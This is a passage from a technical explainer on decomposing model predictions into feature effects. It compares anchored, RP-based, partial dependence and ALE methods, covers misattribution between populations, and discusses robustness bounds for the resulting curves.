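Anchoring at the average input, (0, 0), gives an error of 1.5. Anchoring at (0.71, 0.71), where the output equals its average of 0.5, gives an error of 3.75. Both errors are larger than the 1.25 from always predicting the average output.

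*Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions* (Rahman, 2013) bounds the expected error when the anchor is random. For x1·x2 with independent standard normal features and an anchor drawn from the same distribution, omitting the interaction gives an expected error of 4, compared with 1 for functional ANOVA. A single baseline is therefore a poor choice for summarising predictions over a population. It makes more sense when one input point has a special status. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) gives the example of functions with a huge or infinite number of inputs, where an evaluation can change only finitely many of them from a default value.

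### Is P6 too strong?

Iwasawa and Matsumori build a centred version of the anchored split, which they call the RP-based decomposition. RP_J(x_J) is the prediction with every feature outside J set to a representative value, such as its mean or median. Using RP_J as the starting point of their construction theorem gives

f1(x1) = RP_1(x1) − E[RP_1(X1)]

f12(x1, x2) = RP_12(x1, x2) − RP_1(x1) − RP_2(x2) − constant.

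The theorem guarantees P1 to P5. P6 fails because fixing a feature at one value generally gives a different result from averaging over it, even when the features are independent.

The argument for P6 is that it excludes senseless decompositions, but the example given to support it already fails P2. A stronger example is x1·x2² with independent standard normal features. Raising x1 raises the prediction at every input except those with x2 = 0. Because the representative value of x2 is 0, the RP-based main effect of x1 is zero, while P6 requires it to be x1.

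Another method they describe, for polynomials, has a similar problem. It rewrites the polynomial in terms of each feature's difference from its mean and reads the components off the new formula. Storing x2 + 5 instead of x2 then no longer changes the components, which was the earlier objection to reading them off the written formula. The method meets P1 to P5, but it also gives x1 no main effect in x1·x2².

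Iwasawa and Matsumori nevertheless suspect that P6 is too strict and say that methods that violate it deserve study. They point out that using a representative value can reveal effects that averaging hides. For x1·x2, PD gives x1 a flat line, but setting x2 to a representative value of 1 gives x1 a slope of 1. One of their hybrids pairs ALE main effects with RP-based interactions.

P6 also has a loophole, because it doesn't cover dependent features. A rule can meet all six requirements by averaging when the features are exactly independent and using a baseline otherwise. Such a rule would return the RP-based components on almost any real data set.

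P6 makes sense for someone who wants to know how a feature affects predictions across a population. But a doctor comparing a patient with a healthy one, or an engineer comparing a design with the standard one, needs a decomposition relative to that baseline, which P6 would rule out. It is therefore better to treat P6 as a choice about which question to answer than as a condition for validity.

### Predictions for inputs that never occur

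Suppose a town has only small houses with one bathroom and large houses with two, in equal numbers. Model A is the earlier price model, which predicts 200 for the small houses and 350 for the large ones. It also predicts 250 for a small house with two bathrooms and 300 for a large house with one. Model B is identical except that it predicts 900 for a small house with two bathrooms. The two models agree on every house in the town.

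| | PD, small | PD, large | Conditional average, small | Conditional average, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 225 | 325 | 200 | 350 |
| Model B | 550 | 325 | 200 | 350 |

According to PD, being large adds 100 in model A and subtracts 225 in model B. The whole difference comes from the models' predictions for a kind of house that doesn't exist there. Critics of PD object that nothing in the training data constrains such predictions. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) describes this objection as a major reason for methods that use the data distribution.

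Defenders of PD can reply that model B does predict 900, and that anyone who plans to use it in another town needs to know this. They can also point out that the conditional difference of 150 includes the 50 that model A adds for the second bathroom, so it misdescribes how the model uses size.

The critics can also reply that prices in this town can't show how much of the 150 is due to size, so model A's figure of 100 reflects the model's form rather than evidence about houses. As with Apley's regression tree, this limits what we can learn from PD about the real relationship, but not what we can learn about the model.

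ALE is usually a compromise, but when a feature has only two values, the smallest possible change is from small to large. ALE therefore has to evaluate the model on the same nonexistent houses and returns the same 100 and −225. Anchored decompositions have this problem too, because they combine baseline values of some features with arbitrary values of others.

### When two populations follow the same rule

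Using the data distribution causes a different problem when someone compares two populations. Quintero and colleagues consider a mayor who finds that graduates of a job-training programme earn less in city K than in city H. The graduates may differ between the cities, or the local labour markets may reward similar graduates differently. Economists often separate these explanations with the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which assumes the outcome is linear in the features.

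Quintero and colleagues extend it to nonlinear models by decomposing each population's prediction function into components. To measure how much of the gap comes from a different outcome rule for a feature set S, they subtract H's component for S from K's and average the difference over population H. If both populations follow the same rule, the result should be zero for every S.

Their simplest example is f = x1 + x2 in both populations, with independent features. All the feature means are zero except that X1 averages μ in K. The average outcome is therefore higher by μ in K, entirely because of X1. With μ = 10, functional ANOVA gives:

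| Component | In H | In K | K minus H, averaged over H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Main effect of x1 | x1 | x1 − 10 | −10 |
| Main effect of x2 | x2 | x2 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader could take the −10 to mean that K rewards feature 1 less than H does, although both use the same rule. The last column sums to zero, as it must whenever the two functions are identical, so the total is correct and only the individual components are misleading.

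Centring causes the error in this example. Any method with additive recovery that also meets P1 returns x1 − 10 in K, so every interaction decomposition makes the same error. Dropping P1 would fix this example but not their example for ALE, where the slopes change as well. In that example, the function is x1·x2 and the features are independent with variance 1. The means of x1 and x2 are 1 and 0 in H, and 0 and μ in K. The average outcome is zero in both populations, but the ALE main effect of x1 is zero in H and μ·x1 in K. This attributes a difference of μ to the rule for feature 1, which is cancelled by a contribution of −μ from the interaction.

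For functional ANOVA, a component avoids the error exactly when K's version of it averages zero over population H. If f is a sum of one-feature terms and the features are independent, each term must therefore have the same average in both populations. Quintero and colleagues consider that unrealistic. The share of workers with a high-school diploma, for example, is unlikely to be identical in two cities. They also prove that, under a mild condition on the two distributions, functional ANOVA avoids the error for every possible f only if the distributions are the same.

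Their general result is that a decomposition never misattributes if and only if its components don't depend on the data distribution. They prove the "only if" part for features with countably many values, under smoothness assumptions, and conjecture it for continuous features. The "only if" part also follows directly from their definition. If a method never misattributes, the component computed from population K has the same average over population H as the component computed from H. Replacing K with any other population therefore leaves the average over H unchanged. If this holds for every H, the component itself can't change.

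As Quintero and colleagues point out, functional ANOVA with a fixed uniform distribution gives identical rules identical components even when the populations differ. The anchored decomposition with a fixed baseline does too, but both methods may evaluate the model far from the data. Quintero and colleagues leave this conflict unresolved. One possible compromise is to use pooled data from the two populations as the reference for both. Identical rules still get identical components, but if each population has its own fitted model, each model is evaluated on inputs that may be common only in the other population.

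When the rules differ, the attribution depends on which reference is chosen, even if that reference is held fixed. Suppose the outcome is x1 in H and 2·x1 in K, and X1 averages 10 in H. The decomposition attributes the entire difference of 10 to feature 1 if the baseline is 0, but to the constant if the baseline is 10.

### How far the curves move

Even within one population, the reference is only a sample, and someone may have tampered with it. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derive limits on how far a curve can move when the data or the model changes. If all predictions lie between −B and B, changing the data moves PD at any point by at most

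2B·d,

where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

They illustrate the dependence on the data with a function that is 1 when x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For any positive x1, PD is the probability that X2 is positive. This is 0.5 if X2 is uniform between −1 and 1, and 0.75 if X2 is uniform between −1 and 3. The distance d is 0.5 and B is 1, so the bound allows a change of 1, four times the actual change of 0.25.

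For ALE, the corresponding bound is

2L·(x − x_min)·d_max,

where L limits how steep f can be, x_min is the value where accumulation starts, and d_max is the largest distance between the old and new conditional distributions of the other features. The bound grows along the curve because ALE accumulates errors as well as effects. It doesn't cover tree ensembles, whose jumps have no finite L.

The two methods also respond to different changes in the data. In the running example, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the PD curve of x1 flat but increases the ALE curve's rise between x1 = 0 and x1 = 3 from 2.25 to 2.7.

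If the model changes instead, PD moves by at most the largest difference between the old and new predictions at any input, realistic or not. Conditional averages move by at most the largest difference within the data's domain. For example, the two price models differ by 650 for one nonexistent kind of house. Switching from A to B moves the PD of "small" by 325 but doesn't change the conditional averages. ALE moves by at most the largest difference between the old and new models' slopes, multiplied by the distance from x_min.

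Baniecki and colleagues tested how changes to the reference data affect feature-effect curves for neural networks trained on three data sets, covering credit repayment, diabetes and a synthetic task. They either added random noise to the data or used a genetic algorithm to search for the changes that would move a curve most. The search could drastically change most of the curve values they examined on the diabetes data, but it often had little success on the synthetic data. On average, PD was more robust than conditional averages. The main experiments didn't include ALE, so they don't show whether PD or ALE is more robust in practice.

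To test the effect of model changes, Baniecki and colleagues added noise to the weights of networks trained on six data sets, one layer after another from the last to the first, and repeated this 20 times. In many cases ALE curves changed much less than PD curves or conditional averages. They count this against ALE, because an explanation should change when the model it explains has changed drastically. Part of the gap may have a harmless cause. If noise raises every prediction by the same amount, the shape of the feature's effect doesn't change. The PD curve still rises by that amount, but an ALE curve that starts at zero stays where it is.
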